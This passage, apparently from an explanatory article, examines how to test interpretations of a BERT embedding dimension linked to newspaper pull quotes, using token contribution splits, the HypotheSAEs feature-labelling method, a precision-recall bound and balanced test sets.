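h(t, 294) / T

and the contributions add up to the sentence's activation. BERT splits "It's about equal rights." into seven tokens and adds a marker at each end, which makes nine. With invented values, the split could look like this:

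| Token | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| it | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| ' | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| s | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| about | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| equal | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| rights | 1.9 | 0.21 |
| . | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Closing marker | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| **Sentence** | **5.4 in total** | **0.60** |

(The rounded contributions add up to 0.59.)

"Equal" and "rights" account for 65 per cent of this activation, which would fit the published label. The analyst could repeat the split for all 2,000 sentences in the high group and average the values for each word. The analyst should then subtract the typical value for all tokens from each average, in case the dimension is slightly positive everywhere.

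This would also include quotation marks and pronouns in the results. The quoted-speech hypothesis would gain a lot of support if the quotation mark, "I" and "we" had the highest values, and would lose some if they had ordinary values and words such as "rights" and "fair" stood out.

The split is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't prove which word caused the activation. The value at "rights" may partly reflect a quotation mark or a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence. Removing the quotation mark and recomputing all the values would show how much it affects the value at "rights".

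Any label that passes these tests on news should then be tested on another collection, such as novels or product reviews, with the same label, raters and score. The patterns in the texts at one end of a BERT neuron's range often changed from one collection to the next, so a new term list alone wouldn't be enough. A label that works only on news may still be useful to a newspaper editor, as long as that limit is stated with the label.

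### Testing the link with pull quotes

None of these tests shows whether social justice content predicts pull quotes, because they compare the label only with the dimension. Testing that would require marking which sentences in unseen articles are about social justice and measuring how well those marks predict pull quotes.

Movva and colleagues included this step in HypotheSAEs, a program that looks for text features that predict an outcome. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the texts' embeddings and selects the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then labels each feature by comparing ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly. Another language model applies each label to texts not used in the earlier steps, and a regression tests whether the label predicts the outcome in those texts.

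They tried 20 labels on each of three datasets: pairs of news headlines with their click rates, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches by members of Congress with the speaker's party. Of the 60 labels, 45 were significant on the new texts after a correction for multiple tests. The best of the three comparison methods produced 24 significant labels.

The headlines are the closest match to pull quotes. They came from Upworthy, which had shown different readers different headlines for the same article. All 20 labels together predicted the more popular headline with an AUC of 69 per cent, but the significant labels individually had AUCs of only 51 to 58 per cent. Single themes seem to have small effects here too, as the formula suggests for pull quotes.

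Some of the results also conflict with the advice in the pull-quote paper. Headlines about politicians, political topics or collective human responsibility got fewer clicks. Upworthy's readers and Canadian editors may want different things, but the conflict is a good reason to test a theme before recommending it to writers.

#### Why a plausible label may not predict

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a label can differ from its feature. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts where something is present and texts where it is absent. Then

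|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ δ

where

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts in which the label or the feature is absent)

Recall is the share of the feature's active texts that fit the label. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that also activate the feature. If both are close to 1, δ is close to 0, and the label must predict the outcome about as well as the feature does.

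For dimension 294, the feature could be membership of the high group. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, about 11 per cent of that group and 3.7 per cent of the remaining sentences are pull quotes, so S is about 0.07. With that S, the formula gives a guarantee that the label predicts pull quotes only if precision and recall are both above roughly 93 per cent. "Social justice" is unlikely to come close, so although it might still predict pull quotes, the dimension's AUC would not guarantee it.

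An experiment with the restaurant reviews shows how much the wording of a label matters. For each of 20 features, the program wrote ten labels from different samples of reviews. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best label of each feature and 0.53 for the worst. The 20 best labels together explained 76 per cent of the variance in star ratings, compared with 61 per cent for the 20 worst.

One feature's best label, about disputes over billing or refunds, explained 10 per cent of the variance by itself. Its worst label, about the restaurant responding to a problem or complaint, sounds similar but explained only 0.3 per cent. Either label would have seemed reasonable for a word list containing "refund", "manager" and "charged".

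#### Holding the theme or the quotation fixed

Even if a label predicts pull quotes, it may not explain why the dimension predicts them. Social justice may often come up in quoted speech, for example, and editors may choose those sentences because they are speech. To test whether the theme explains the dimension's predictions, someone could make the theme equally common in pull quotes and other sentences, then recompute the dimension's AUC.

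In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a similar design for gender and profession. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession, where a classifier that relied on gender would fail. Removing gender information with their specialised sparse autoencoders improved accuracy for the worst-performing group by 12.5 per cent.

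A balanced pull-quote set would have the same share of sentences about social justice in its positive and negative examples. If the AUC of dimension 294 stayed near 63.5 per cent on this set, the theme would explain almost none of the 13.5 points above chance. If the AUC fell to 55 per cent, the theme would explain 8.5 of those points. A second set could balance quoted speech instead, and a third could balance both.

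Another way to do this is to include quotation as a known factor when choosing which features to study. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs, which can select features with any statistical model, to let researchers name such factors in advance. In the pull-quote study, each one-feature classifier could have had the number of quotation marks as a second input. The five best dimensions would then have been those that most improved predictions beyond what the number of quotation marks achieved, and they might have had quite different term lists.

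### In defence of the word list

The pull-quote method is useful for generating guesses. It needs only embeddings, sorting and word counts, so it can cover hundreds of dimensions with very little computation. The same sentences and settings always give the same list, whereas a language model may write a different label each time. Anyone who doubts a term, such as "social justice" in dimension 294, can also look up the sentences it came from, which might take five minutes.

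The results for SASC also give some support to word lists, since n-gram summaries alone were often right about the artificial modules, which had a correct explanation to find. The summaries would probably do much worse on ordinary embedding dimensions, which may not have one.

A guess also doesn't need proof to be worth testing. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, and it treats listing the candidates as a separate task. Many other methods work well for concepts that have already been named but are less suited to suggesting new ones. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) similarly generates hypotheses and then tests them in a separate step.

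This defence covers the term lists and the labels, which Bohn and Ling call interpretations, but not the advice to writers, which depends on the themes themselves attracting readers. In 2020, testing every label on thousands of sentences would have required a lot of human rating. By early 2025, HypotheSAEs could find, label and test 20 features of congressional speeches in 18 minutes for \$1.29, so cost is no longer a good reason to stop at the word list.
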